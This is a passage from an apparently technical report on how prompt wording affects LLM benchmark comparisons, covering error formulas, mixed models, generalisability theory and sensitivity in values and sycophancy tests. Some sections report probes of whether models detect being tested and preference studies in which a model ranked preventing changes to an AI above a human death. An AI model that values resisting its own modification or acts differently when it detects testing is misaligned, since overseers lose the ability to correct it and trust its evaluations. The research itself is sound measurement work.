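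Repeated runs are also expensive when the prompts are long. Lior and colleagues left out commercial models partly for this reason, estimating that GPT-4 would cost about $100 for a single dataset. *ReliableEval*, a later paper by Lior, Habba and colleagues, proposes a way to estimate how many draws are enough.

### What current software supports

Some evaluation tools assign templates at random and others run every template on every item, although both kinds may advertise "multiple prompts".

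Unitxt, an open-source library from IBM Research, can do the first. If an evaluator supplies a list of templates, Unitxt picks one at random for each item and records which one it used. It seeds each draw with the item's text and reference answer, so every model gets the same template for the same item as long as the list and settings stay the same. This serves the same purpose as the shared table in step 4. If the prompt includes worked examples, they appear in the same template as the item.

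However, the software does not balance the draw by subject or correct answer. With 500 items and six templates, each template would usually get between 75 and 92 items. A template in this library also contains the rules for cleaning up the model's reply before scoring (Bandel, Perlitz and colleagues, *Unitxt*, 2024). Evaluators therefore need to check that all the templates use the same rules, because the scoring must stay the same.

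Other harnesses can also use Unitxt's templates. *Advancing Customizable Benchmarking in HELM via Unitxt Integration*, by Mai, Bandel and colleagues, describes how to run them in HELM, and the *Task Configuration Reference* for EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness shows how to name one there. The examples in both documents name a single template, so every item gets the same wording.

EleutherAI's harness also includes the tasks by Nalbandyan and colleagues, which use a crossed design. Every item runs under all ten prompts, and the results include the average accuracy, the highest and lowest accuracy, and a *consistency rate*. For each item, this rate is the share of pairs of answers that agree. If a model answers C under eight prompts and A under the other two, 29 of the 45 pairs agree, which is 64 per cent. (The printed formula counts each pair twice, so anyone who copies it should halve the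 result.)

The consistency rate can't be calculated from one random template per item, because it requires testing the same item under several prompts. It also does not always rise with accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Llama-3.1-70B was 6.6 points more accurate than Llama-3-70B, but its consistency rate was slightly lower, at 70.8 per cent against 72. Only some of the ten prompts ask the model to reason step by step, so they are not a strict template family.

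For ordinary tasks in the same harness, EleutherAI provides a setting that changes the prompt format for a whole run, but the documented options do not include drawing a format at random for each item. An evaluator can still build a crossed design, in which every item appears in every format, by running the test once per format and keeping the scoring the same.

A harness without that feature can still run the procedure. The evaluator first makes the table of items and templates and builds the 500 finished prompts, then replaces each question in the data file with its finished prompt and records the template number in another column. The harness then only has to send the text unchanged.

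## How many wordings are needed, and how wide are the error bars?

The number of templates a comparison needs depends mostly on how much the gap between the models changes from one wording to the next. If the gap typically changes by about 3 points, six templates remove most of the extra uncertainty on a 500-item test. When each item gets one randomly chosen template, using six templates instead of one requires no extra model calls.

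Researchers usually express the uncertainty as a *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured gap and the true one. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured gap.

### Four parts of the error

On a single item, the gap is 1 if only model A is right, −1 if only model B is right, and 0 otherwise. It varies for four reasons:

| Symbol | Why the gap varies | Example value |
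|---|---|---|
| a | A is better than B on some items and worse on others | 0.40 |
| t | Some templates suit A better than B across the whole test | 0.03 |
| w | A template suits A better than B on a particular item | 0.20 |
| e | Either model may answer differently if the same prompt is run again | 0.30 |

The values are invented. Each is a standard deviation, so a t of 0.03 means the gap typically moves by 3 percentage points when the template changes. This movement is the model-by-wording interaction from the start of the report.

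When independent errors are averaged, the variance of the average is the variance of one error divided by the number of errors. With N items and K templates, the variance of the measured gap is therefore:

- One template for all items: a²/N + t² + (w² + e²)/N
- One random template per item, in equal numbers: a²/N + t²/K + (w² + e²)/N
- Crossed design: a²/N + t²/K + (w² + e²)/(NK)

A single template has the same effect on the gap for all N items, so averaging over items leaves t² unchanged. With random assignment, the gap includes the average of K template effects. The crossed design uses the same K templates and N items but averages w and e over all NK combinations.

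These are the results for 500 items and six templates, with the variances in squared percentage points:

| Design | Items | Templates | Item-template effects and chance | Total | Standard error | Calls per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template | 3.2 | 9.0 | 2.6 | 14.8 | 3.8 points | 500 |
| One random template per item | 3.2 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 7.3 | 2.7 points | 500 |
| Crossed | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 5.1 | 2.3 points | 3,000 |

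Random assignment lowers the standard error by 1.1 points without adding calls. The crossed design lowers it by another 0.4 points but needs six times as many calls. An evaluator who can make 3,000 calls and has enough questions would do better to use 3,000 different questions with one random template each, which gives a standard error of 1.6 points.

### Why more items don't help

Evaluators usually calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the gap across items by √N. In this example, the formula gives about 2.4 points both for one template and for random assignment. Both estimates are too low, and the one for a single template is much too low, because that template's effect is the same on every item and so adds nothing to the variation between items.

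Suppose A leads B by 6 points under one template. The usual formula gives an interval from 1.3 to 10.7 points, so A seems clearly better. With the full standard error of 3.8 points, the interval runs from −1.5 to 13.5, so B could be the better model.

The usual formula understates the standard error more severely as items are added. With 5,000 items it gives 0.8 points, but the real standard error for a single template is still 3.1 points. A nominal 95 per cent interval would contain the true gap 78 per cent of the time with 500 items and 37 per cent of the time with 5,000. Random assignment over six templates lowers the real standard error with 5,000 items to 1.4 points, which is still above the formula's 0.8.

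*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports the same pattern in a simulation based on data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Intervals based on one LLM judge with one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but with 2,000 matches they contained the target only 78 per cent of the time.

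The same limit applies to other choices that affect a whole test. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, studied the choice of LLM judge. If a judge favours one system, the comparison can be corrected by adding judges but not by adding items.

### Why both models should share the assignment

In these formulas, t leaves out the shared wording effect, which cancels only if both models get the same template. If two laboratories each pick a template independently, and the shared effect has a standard deviation of 4 points, the variance of the difference between the models increases by 2 × 4² = 32, and the standard error rises from 3.8 to 6.8 points.

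With one random template per item, separate tables for the two models do less harm. Each model still gets every template equally often, so a template's effect on the whole test cancels, but its effects on single items don't. For example, a wording might make one question ambiguous for both models, and with separate tables only B might get that wording. If such shared effects on single items have a standard deviation of 0.20, separate tables raise the standard error from 2.7 to 2.9 points.

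### Choosing the number of templates

This table gives the standard error in points for 500 items with one random template each. The other values are the same as before:

| Templates | t = 1 point | t = 3 points | t = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 24 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

If t is 1 point, one template is nearly as good as 24, but if t is 5 points, 12 templates are worth writing. However, the evaluator has to write and check each template, and adding templates leaves fewer items for each, which makes the gap measured under each one less precise.

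Real values of t vary widely, and one faulty template can matter more than the number of templates. On MMLU, Messing found average scores between 83.9 and 85.3 per cent under four templates, and prompt wording accounted for only 2.7 per cent of the error variance. A fifth template, which Messing left out, did not tell the models to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off as a result. Including it and counting those replies as wrong would have raised wording's share of the error variance to 70 per cent.

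For agents, t can be larger. Messing reanalysed results from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, with 17 models and six agent harnesses. The interaction between model and harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 points per model, or about 5 points for the gap between two models (3.5 × √2). The published intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. Once Messing included the harness effect, the intervals overlapped for all 16. Only part of that effect comes from wording, because the harnesses differed in their tools and the way they ran the model as well as in their instructions.

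An evaluator can estimate t from a crossed design. If A's lead under six templates is 4, 8, 1, 6, 3 and 8 points, the variance of the leads is 8. Item-template effects and chance would produce a variance of 2.6 even if t were zero, so t² is about 5.4 and t is about 2.3 points. The estimate is rough, because a standard deviation calculated from six values has a 95 per cent interval from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate.

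Estimating t is harder still with one random template per item, because each template's gap has a standard error of about 5.9 points even if the templates are equally good. That is too large to detect a t of 3 points reliably. Messing recommends running a small crossed pilot to find out where most of the variance comes from. A pilot is good enough for choosing a design, but one with 100 items and six templates would still give only a rough estimate of t.

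To separate w from e, the evaluator also needs a repeat baseline. In Anand's baseline, chance variation at first appeared to be zero because the service that passed requests to the models had stored earlier replies and returned exact copies for 99.8 per cent of the repeats. Anand discovered the problem after noticing that the replies had the same identification numbers.

### These six wordings, or all equivalent wordings?

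"A beats B under these six templates" is a narrower claim than "A beats B under wordings of this kind". For the narrower claim, statisticians treat the templates as *fixed*, meaning that only these six matter. Their average effect is then part of the gap being estimated, so t drops out of the error. For the broader claim, statisticians treat the templates as *random*, meaning a sample from the many that the evaluator could have written. The error then includes t²/K, because another six templates would have given a different average.

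The standard errors in the example are:

| Design | Claim about the templates used | Claim about all equivalent wordings |
|---|---|---|
| One template | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| One random template per item | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Crossed | 1.9 | 2.3 |

The usual formula's 2.4 points is therefore correct for the narrower claim. The mistake is to use it for the broader one.

Psychologists have argued about this mistake for half a century. Suppose an experimenter tests 50 people on 20 nouns and 20 verbs to find out whether people recognise nouns faster than verbs. An analysis that treats only the people as a sample can show that other people would probably respond in the same way to those 40 words, but not that other nouns and verbs would give the same result. The psychologist Herbert H. Clark named this error in the title of his 1973 paper, *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*.

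In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments involving both people and words. They found that tests which treated only the people or only the words as a sample could, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times as many false positives as intended.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, raised the same objection to experiments in which people respond to photographs of individuals. Researchers wanted to draw conclusions about whole social groups, but they seldom allowed for the possibility that other photographs might have given different results. Judd and colleagues' solution was a statistical model that treats both the participants and the photographs as samples. In a comparison of language models, the templates correspond to the photographs.

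Current studies of language models make both kinds of claim. *Measured or Real?* (2026) gives every model the same 16 prompts, which combine four wordings with four orders of the answer options. It estimates the average gap over a population of items but keeps the prompts fixed, and advises always reporting a ranking with its prompt setting. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three prompts as a sample from a wider set of common strategies. Three is a small sample, and one of the prompts would not belong in a template family because it asks for step-by-step reasoning.

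The broader claim assumes that the six wordings are a random sample of all equivalent wordings, and no formula can check this. Nobody has a full list to sample from. Evaluators write the templates or have a model write them, and six templates by one author may be more alike than six by different authors. In that case, t will be too small and the interval too narrow.

### Mixed models

The model that Judd and colleagues recommend is a *mixed model*, so called because it contains both fixed and random effects. For a crossed design, the evaluator can fit one to the gaps with a single line in lme4, a package for the statistical language R:

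```
gap ~ 1 + (1 | item) + (1 | template)
```

The first 1 stands for the average gap. Each bracket makes the software treat the items or templates as a sample and estimate how much the gap varies between them. The remaining variation is w and e together. With one random template per item, the item bracket has to be removed because each item appears only once.

The software reports the average gap with a standard error that includes t²/K. With only six templates, the interval should extend more than two standard errors on each side of the average, because t is uncertain. If wording caused nearly all of the error, the interval would need to extend about 2.6 standard errors on each side.

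The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tries out mixed models on AI tests in its report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). NIST calls them one promising approach and leaves the choice of method to the evaluator. The report distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the items in the test, from *generalised accuracy*, its performance on all items of the same kind. This is the same choice between fixed and random effects, applied to items instead of templates.

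NIST's *New Report* summarises tests of 22 models on three benchmarks. According to the report, the usual formula gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. The example with one template shows why. If both the items and the template are fixed, chance is the only remaining source of error, and the standard error falls from 2.4 to 1.3 points. Intervals for generalised accuracy are wider than those for benchmark accuracy, so two models can differ significantly on the items in a test without differing significantly on items of that kind in general.

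Keller and colleagues use a *generalised linear mixed model*, which suits answers that are either right or wrong. It predicts the logarithm of the odds of a right answer instead of the score itself. The method gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than simple averages did, but it needs more assumptions, such as how item difficulty is distributed.

It also separates differences between items from inconsistency on the same item. The tested models averaged about 83 per cent on two BIG-bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables and one on whether arguments are logically valid. They were more consistent on each table question, but the table questions differed more from one another, which the average scores alone would not have shown.

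An evaluator can add templates to such a model in the same way as items. The variance split in *Brittlebench* (Romanou and colleagues) can't replace this, because it treats each change of wording as belonging to one item. Its single prompt component therefore combines t and w.

### Generalisability theory

*Generalisability theory* is an older framework for the same problem. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book, mainly for tests in which several people rate the same candidates. In this framework, the *object of measurement* is what the test is meant to measure, and a *facet* is any choice that could have been different, such as the rater or the question. Researchers first estimate how much each facet contributes to the variance, then calculate how reliable the result would be with more raters or questions.

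Here the object is the language model, and the facets are templates and items. For a crossed design, the *generalisability coefficient* is

coefficient = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × template)/K + V(model × item)/N + V(rest)/(NK)],

where V stands for variance. A coefficient of 1 means that the measured differences between models are all real, and 0 means that they are all error. Researchers often aim for 0.8. The last three terms are the error in one model's score, which is half the variance of the gap between two models.

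As N grows, the terms with N in them disappear and the coefficient approaches

V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × template)/K].

This is the highest value an evaluator can reach with K templates, however many items the test has. Anand derived the same kind of ceiling for judges. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, a reliability of 0.75 required 30 items with two judges or 77 items with one. One judge could not reach 0.8 with any number of items.

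The coefficient also depends on which models are compared. In the crossed design from the example, which has a standard error of 2.3 points, the coefficient is 0.97 if the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, but 0.61 if the standard deviation is 2 points, although the test is equally precise in both cases. The standard error of the gap is therefore more useful for comparing two particular models, and it is also easier to estimate. In Anand's data, the uncertainty in the smallest detectable difference was about 7 per cent, while the uncertainty in the variance between systems was over 100 per cent.

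A study of language models as raters gives an idea of what each facet is worth. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), models rated how appropriate the responses of second-language learners were, so the object was the learner's response and the rating model was a facet:

| Prompts | Models | Runs | Calls per response | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
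| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

Running one prompt five times helped less than running four prompts once each, and cost more. Agreement between runs of a single prompt was 0.93, which made the ratings look far more reliable than they were.

### Thirty-six prompts that were not 36 independent draws

The formulas assume that the K templates are independent, but templates that an evaluator builds by combining parts are not. A study of probes shows how much this dependence can matter.

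A *probe* reads information from a model's internal activity instead of its answers. Some researchers use one to measure whether a model can tell that it is being tested. They record the model's activity on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that describe ordinary use, then subtract one average from the other. The model's score is how well this difference separates new examples of the two kinds.

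In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six texts that announce a test and six that describe ordinary use, and combined them in all 36 pairs, which Noël calls wrappers. The tasks inside the wrappers were identical. Across four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the score rose with model size under 21 wrappers and fell under 15. The correlation with size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, so a researcher who used only one wrapper could have reported either trend.

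Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8 per cent of the variance. With one wrapper, the generalisability coefficient was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it to just 0.021, while unlimited wrappers would raise it to 0.541.

For the full set of 36, the coefficient was 0.629 when Noël analysed the wrappers as independent draws and 0.257 when the analysis took the 6 × 6 structure into account. The higher figure is wrong because each text appears in six wrappers. If one of the texts that announce a test happens to suit the largest model, it does so six times, and the average still contains only six such texts. The correct error from the wrappers is

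V(test text)/6 + V(ordinary text)/6 + V(combination)/36,

where each V is the variance of that part's interaction with the model. Treating the wrappers as independent divides everything by 36. Noël shows that this misses a fraction of each of the first two terms, equal to 1 minus the degrees of freedom for that part (5) divided by the total (35). The analysis therefore leaves out six-sevenths of the error from each set of texts.

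The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary template families. The wrappers differ in content as well as wording, since one describes live human supervisors and others describe different kinds of test. The main coefficients also come from only four models. When Noël repeated the experiment on two other model families, the results had the same pattern, but the coefficients for a single wrapper ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 across all three families.

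### The same problem with lengths and phrasings

The six-template family described earlier combines three lengths with two phrasings, so it has the same structure on a smaller scale. Suppose that t² is still 9 squared points, of which 6 come from length, 2 from phrasing and 1 from the particular combination. Treating the six templates as independent gives 9/6 = 1.5. The correct figure is

6/3 + 2/2 + 1/6 = 3.2,

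because there are only three lengths and two phrasings. With one random template per item, this raises the standard error from 2.7 to 3.0 points. The six templates reduce the error from wording only as much as three independent ones would.

To analyse such a family correctly, the evaluator should record length and phrasing separately and give each its own term in the mixed model:

```
gap ~ 1 + (1 | item) + (1 | length) + (1 | phrasing)
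        + (1 | length:phrasing)
```

Two phrasings or three lengths are too few to estimate a variance well. It is usually better to treat length as fixed, because the evaluator chose short, medium and long on purpose, and to report the gap at each length. The result then applies to those three lengths, and only the phrasings are treated as a sample.

In that case it helps to write six different phrasings, two for each length, instead of using the same two at every length. The error from phrasing and from its combination with length falls from 2/2 + 1/6 ≈ 1.2 to (2 + 1)/6 = 0.5. But the evaluator can no longer compare the same phrasing at different lengths, which makes it harder to tell whether length itself changes the gap.

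### Estimating how many draws are enough

The formulas require values for t and w. *ReliableEval*, the method by Lior and colleagues, avoids them by trying out different numbers of prompts on one model. It has four steps:

1. Choose an acceptable error and how often the result may exceed it. The researchers suggest 1 percentage point and 10 per cent.
2. Define the set of equivalent prompts.
3. Run a cheap reference model under 100 random draws from this set, and treat its average over all 100 as the truth. Then take many random subsets of 1 draw, 2 draws, 3 draws and so on, and find the smallest size at which the subset's average is nearly always within 1 point of the full average. Do the same for the variance.
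4. Test every model under that number of draws, and publish the spread of its scores as well as the average.

The method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution and works with any scoring rule. Lior and colleagues tried it on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using MMLU, GPQA-Diamond and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The number of draws needed varied by test and model. Llama-3.1-8B needed more draws than Llama-3.3-70B, so the smaller model's number could serve as a cautious estimate for the larger one. This won't always hold, and a reference model that is unusually insensitive to wording would give too low a number.

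Estimating the average score to within 1 point takes about (1.96 × s)² draws, where s is the standard deviation of the scores across draws, in points. The multiplier is 1.96 because step 3 in practice allows only 5 per cent of subsets to be further off, which is stricter than the stated 10 per cent. On MMLU, four of the five models had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points or less, so 8 draws are enough for them. The fifth had a standard deviation of 5.6 points, for which the formula gives about 120 draws.

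The subset method could not have produced that figure. It measures each subset's error against the full set of 100 results from which the subset was drawn, so the error always reaches zero at 100. For a model with a standard deviation of 5.6 points, the method would give an answer of about 55 draws. An answer well below 100 is believable, but if it is near 50, the evaluator should start with more than 100 results.

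*ReliableEval* also controls the error in each model's average, not the error in the gap between two models. When both models get the same draws, some of their errors cancel, so fewer draws may be enough for a comparison. An evaluator could instead apply step 3 to the gap between two cheap models. The draws are broader than a template family because they can also change the option labels and the worked examples.

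### Estimating the scores under 100 templates

A company that wants to know how badly a model might do under an unlucky wording needs the distribution of scores over many templates, not just the average. A crossed design, which runs every template on every item, takes 50,000 calls per model with 100 templates and 500 items.

Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced PromptEval in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*. On MMLU, it estimated the distribution of scores across 100 templates with as many model calls as two ordinary runs, or 2 per cent of the calls in a crossed design. The researchers suggest using the 5 per cent quantile of this distribution for a user who knows little about writing prompts, the median for typical performance and the 95 per cent quantile for an expert.

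The method first chooses which combinations of template and item to run. It repeatedly picks a template that has had the fewest items so far, and pairs it with an item that has had the fewest templates. It then fits a logistic model to the results:

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β))),

where θ is how helpful the template is and β is how difficult the item is. In its simplest form this is the Rasch model, which education researchers use to compare pupils who have answered different questions. PromptEval puts templates in the place of pupils.

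Suppose one template has a θ of 1 and a better one has 1.5. On an item with a difficulty of 0, the chance of a right answer rises from 73 to 82 per cent. On a hard item with a difficulty of 2, it rises from 27 to 38 per cent, and on a very easy one with a difficulty of −3, from 98 to 99 per cent. The model can therefore estimate an item's difficulty from results under other templates and use it to predict the result under a template never run on that item.

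Finally, PromptEval scores each template by combining the real results with predictions for the remaining items. With a budget of two runs, each template is tested on only 2 per cent of the items, or 10 items on a 500-item test, so 98 per cent of its score is prediction. The basic Rasch model has a separate parameter for each template and each item, which is too many for so little data. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore also let the model use descriptions of the templates and items, such as numerical summaries of their text, so that similar templates get similar estimates.

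The method depends on several assumptions:

- A better template must be better on every item. The formula has no term for a template that helps with chemistry questions and hurts with history questions, so it ignores w, and describing the templates and items in more detail doesn't change that.
- Once θ and β are known, the results must be independent of each other.
- The proof that the estimates approach the true distribution applies when the numbers of templates and items are both large. It doesn't guarantee accuracy for a family of six.

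The quantiles also describe only the 100 templates the evaluator supplied. These templates are fixed, in the sense used above, so a claim about other wordings requires assuming that the 100 are a fair sample.

To compare two models, the evaluator has to subtract their estimated scores template by template and look at the distribution of the gap, because each model's separate distribution doesn't show how the two differ on the same template. If A scores 80, 75 and 70 under three templates and B scores 70, 75 and 80 under the same three, their quantiles are identical, but A leads by 10 points under the first template and trails by 10 under the third. Each gap contains the prediction errors for both models, so when the scores are estimated from only two runs, the most extreme gaps may be mostly noise.

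## Does wording matter more in tests of values and behaviour?

Wording may matter more in tests of values and behaviour than in tests of ability, but the evidence doesn't settle it, because the two kinds of study usually reword different things and measure the effect in different ways. Ordinary paraphrases seem to change a model's stated opinions much less than a new task, setting or answer format does. Deciding which of these changes count as rewording is a harder problem.

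### No right answer to hold fixed

Templates for a test of ability have to call for the same right answers, but a question about opinions or preferences has no right answer. Tests of honesty or of *sycophancy*, which means telling users what they want to hear, do have better and worse answers, but there the tone of the prompt can be part of what the test measures. Take three ways of asking for feedback:

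- Is this essay any good?
- I worked hard on this essay. Is it any good?
- This is the best essay I have ever written. Don't you agree?

All three wordings ask the model to judge the same essay. The extra words are a nuisance in a test of how well models mark essays, but in a test of sycophancy they supply the pressure the model is supposed to resist. An evaluator testing for sycophancy who treats the three as paraphrases and reports only the average will hide the effect of that pressure.

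### Paraphrased opinion questions

Even plain opinion questions are hard to paraphrase. In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) gave five models 200 questions, along with five paraphrases of each question, and told them to answer only Yes, No or Neither. GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions and paraphrases, and one of the researchers checked them.

One original question is whether higher education should be "provided at no cost to students". A paraphrase of it is whether it would be fair to make university "accessible without financial burden". Someone who wants grants for poorer students and fees for the rest could answer no to the first and yes to the second, so a model that does the same isn't necessarily inconsistent.

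The three steadiest models gave their own most common answer to about 90 per cent of the paraphrases. But a model that answered Yes or No with equal probability would score 69 per cent on this measure, and one that answered Yes to nearly everything would also look steady. Alhetelah and Ahmad therefore report kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. It was 0.67 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.64 for both Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek Reasoner, but only 0.31 for Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

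The differences between some models were much larger than those between wordings. Claude agreed with each of the other models on only 33 to 48 per cent of prompts, so paraphrasing can't explain why its opinions looked different. The researchers conclude that training and design affect stability more than size does, but they list a size for only one of the five models.

### A new setting changes more than a paraphrase

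Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of change directly in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They had models choose between pairs of countries, for example on which has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. The models either answered the bare question or made the choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

Llama-3.3-70B's choices differed significantly in 22 of 60 comparisons between settings, but in only 3 of 30 tests of paraphrases and 8 of 150 tests of temperature. The paraphrases may have had no effect, because 30 independent tests with a 5 per cent threshold would produce three or more significant results by chance about one time in five.

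In a second experiment, five models chose between pairs of outcomes, 50 in all, including sums of money, lives saved and the model's own shutdown. The overall ranking was stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but the *exchange rates*, meaning how much of one outcome is worth as much as another, varied more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest of the five rates was 2.47 times the lowest, and two settings typically differed by a factor of 1.55. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for none of them when given the bare question.

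An irrelevant sentence can change a model's answer. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) asked five open models to fill a gap in a sentence with a masculine or feminine pronoun. In one example, a mechanic tells a customer that the repair is finished. The researchers then added a sentence in front that used "he" or "her" for the customer. The added sentence gives no information about the mechanic's gender, yet it changed the answers of every model, usually towards the pronoun the model had just read.

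For four of the models, the choices in the bare sentences correlated with common stereotypes about each role. With the extra sentence, most of these correlations weakened or disappeared. A test of gender bias that uses only isolated sentences could therefore detect a stereotype that hardly affects the same model in longer texts.

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether each model had a fixed leaning that the extra sentence only shifted. Such a leaning could not explain the answers in 19 to 52 per cent of template pairs, depending on the model. The order of the options also affected the result. For gpt-oss-20b, more than a quarter of pairs failed the test when the masculine pronoun was listed first, but only 3 per cent failed when the feminine pronoun was listed first. The study has no human comparison, so it is unclear whether people would do better.

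### Five ways to measure a preference

Researchers who study *model welfare*, the question of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, try to measure what models prefer. Their findings conflict, but their studies used different models, outcomes and methods. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) held the models and outcomes fixed and changed only the method.

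The study put 15 outcomes to eight models, including shutdown, loss of memory between conversations, repetitive work and human oversight. It used five *instruments*, and ran everything five times:

- The model chooses between two outcomes.
- The model predicts which of two outcomes it would choose.
- The model collects points in a game, where one option also carries a cost that rises through numbered levels. The score is the level at which the model gives up the points.
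- The model plays the same game with the levels described in words.
- The model states the rate at which it would trade one outcome for another.

An instrument is a procedure with its own task, answer format and scoring. A wording is one way of phrasing that task. "Which of these would you prefer?" and "Which of these would you rather have?" are two wordings of the first instrument, whereas asking for a trading rate is a different task. Hung used only one wording for each instrument, so the study does not measure the effect of wording.

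Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.1 70B and a Hermes model built on it) gave too many unusable answers for the main analysis. Claude refused 18 per cent of the requests. That left GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. After putting the scores on a common scale, Hung used generalisability theory to divide up the variance:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
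|---|---|
| Some outcomes score higher than others throughout | 17.9% |
| The order of outcomes changes with the instrument, for all models alike | 29.7% |
| Models order the outcomes differently, whatever the instrument | 2.7% |
| Models order the outcomes differently, in a way that changes with the instrument | 18.6% |
| Repeated runs differ | 31.1% |

Only the third and fourth rows distinguish one model's preferences from another's. Hung's main result is that the fourth row makes up 87.6 per cent of the total for those two rows.

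Noise could produce a figure above zero even if the instruments all measured the same thing. Hung estimated the size of this effect by simulating 200 studies of the same size in which each model had one fixed set of preferences. The average share was 27.8 per cent, 95 per cent of the simulations were below 36.5, and the highest reached 44.2. The real figure is far above this range. It stayed between 77.7 and 93.4 per cent when Hung left out any one instrument, any one model, or four outcomes that fitted the game's verbal scale badly.

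The two rows together account for only 21 per cent of the variance, so the instrument does not determine 87.6 per cent of a model's answers. The share is small partly because the five models had similar preferences. Their orderings, averaged over the instruments, correlated with each other at 0.62 to 0.95. Small differences in preference are hard to reproduce, just as the ranking of closely matched models is easily changed.

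The instruments also fell into groups. Choosing and predicting a choice put the outcomes in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99, and the two versions of the game had a correlation of 0.86. Direct choice had correlations of only 0.01 and −0.29 with the games. Replacing numbers with words in the game, the closest thing in the study to a rewording, mattered much less than changing the task. But these correlations come from averages over all eight models, so they don't show whether differences between models persisted when the instrument changed.

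Reliability varied greatly between outcomes. The generalisability coefficient was 0.89 for human oversight, so models that were more willing to accept its loss under one instrument tended to be more willing under the others. It was zero for four outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights and the ability to leave a distressing conversation. As Hung acknowledges, this doesn't show that models are indifferent to these outcomes. The coefficient could also be zero if all five models had the same strong preference.

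Hung estimates that reaching a coefficient of 0.8 for the whole set of preferences would take about 38 instruments. This assumes that each new instrument differs from the others as much as these five differ from each other on average, and five more versions of the points game would not differ that much.

### A thousand templates and a slanted phrase

Models' political opinions look steadier in a much larger study, *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026). It combined 3,916 templates from real requests for writing help with 212 political issues, each in a neutral, a positive and a negative version. The study ran 1,000 of the templates on ten models and used a language model to label the stance of every reply, from entirely in favour to entirely against.

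These templates differ far more than paraphrases do. Some ask for an essay, and one asks for "a very bad and chaotic rap". Even so, with the neutral versions, each model took the same stance in at least half of its replies on 156 to 180 of the 212 issues. That stance could be a neutral one, but a model with no settled tendencies would be unlikely to produce this result.

Röttger and colleagues found that 250 templates gave almost the same results as 1,000. However, every template for an issue uses the same phrase to name it, so adding templates can't correct any slant in that phrase.

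*Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. The study compared templated prompts with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote individually, across six topics. On a scale from −2 to 2, GPT-5.4 mini's replies to prompts meant to be neutral were on average 0.48 points from neutral with the templates and 0.07 with the individual prompts. When asked for information on climate change, the model leaned towards urgent action by 1.63 points with the templates and 0.39 with the individual prompts.

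All 50 of those templates used the supposedly neutral phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which implies that a response is needed. Climate change and the war in Ukraine accounted for 85 per cent of the difference between the two methods. Chalkidis wrote these phrases for the new study, so we can't tell from the result how slanted the ones in IssueBench are. There is also no true value to show which method came closer to the model's real leaning.

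A slanted phrase does less harm when the aim is to compare models, because any effect the models share cancels out of the difference between their scores. The phrase would still make every model look more partisan than it is.

### Honesty and sycophancy under 26 variations

There is less evidence on behaviour. In July 2026, a team on an AI safety training course spent five days testing whether rewording changes the results of three tests. MASK measures honesty, APE measures whether a model tries to persuade people, and the team's own test measures sycophancy. They ran 14 models under 26 prompt variations, from typos to changes in tone.

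The team expected larger models to be less affected and deeper changes to matter more than superficial ones. The results supported neither idea, and most effects differed between models and tests. Only presenting a request as hypothetical had a consistent effect, which was to make models more sycophantic. This effect was stronger in less capable models, although that trend came largely from a few weak Llama models.

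To test so many combinations, the team used only two base prompts each for MASK and APE and three for sycophancy. They ran each base prompt 20 times and each variation four times. In MASK and APE, where every answer either passes or fails, this gives 8 answers per model for each variation and 40 for the baseline. If a model fails half the time, the difference between the two failure rates has a standard error of 19 percentage points, so a single variation would have to change the failure rate by almost 40 points to be distinguishable from chance.

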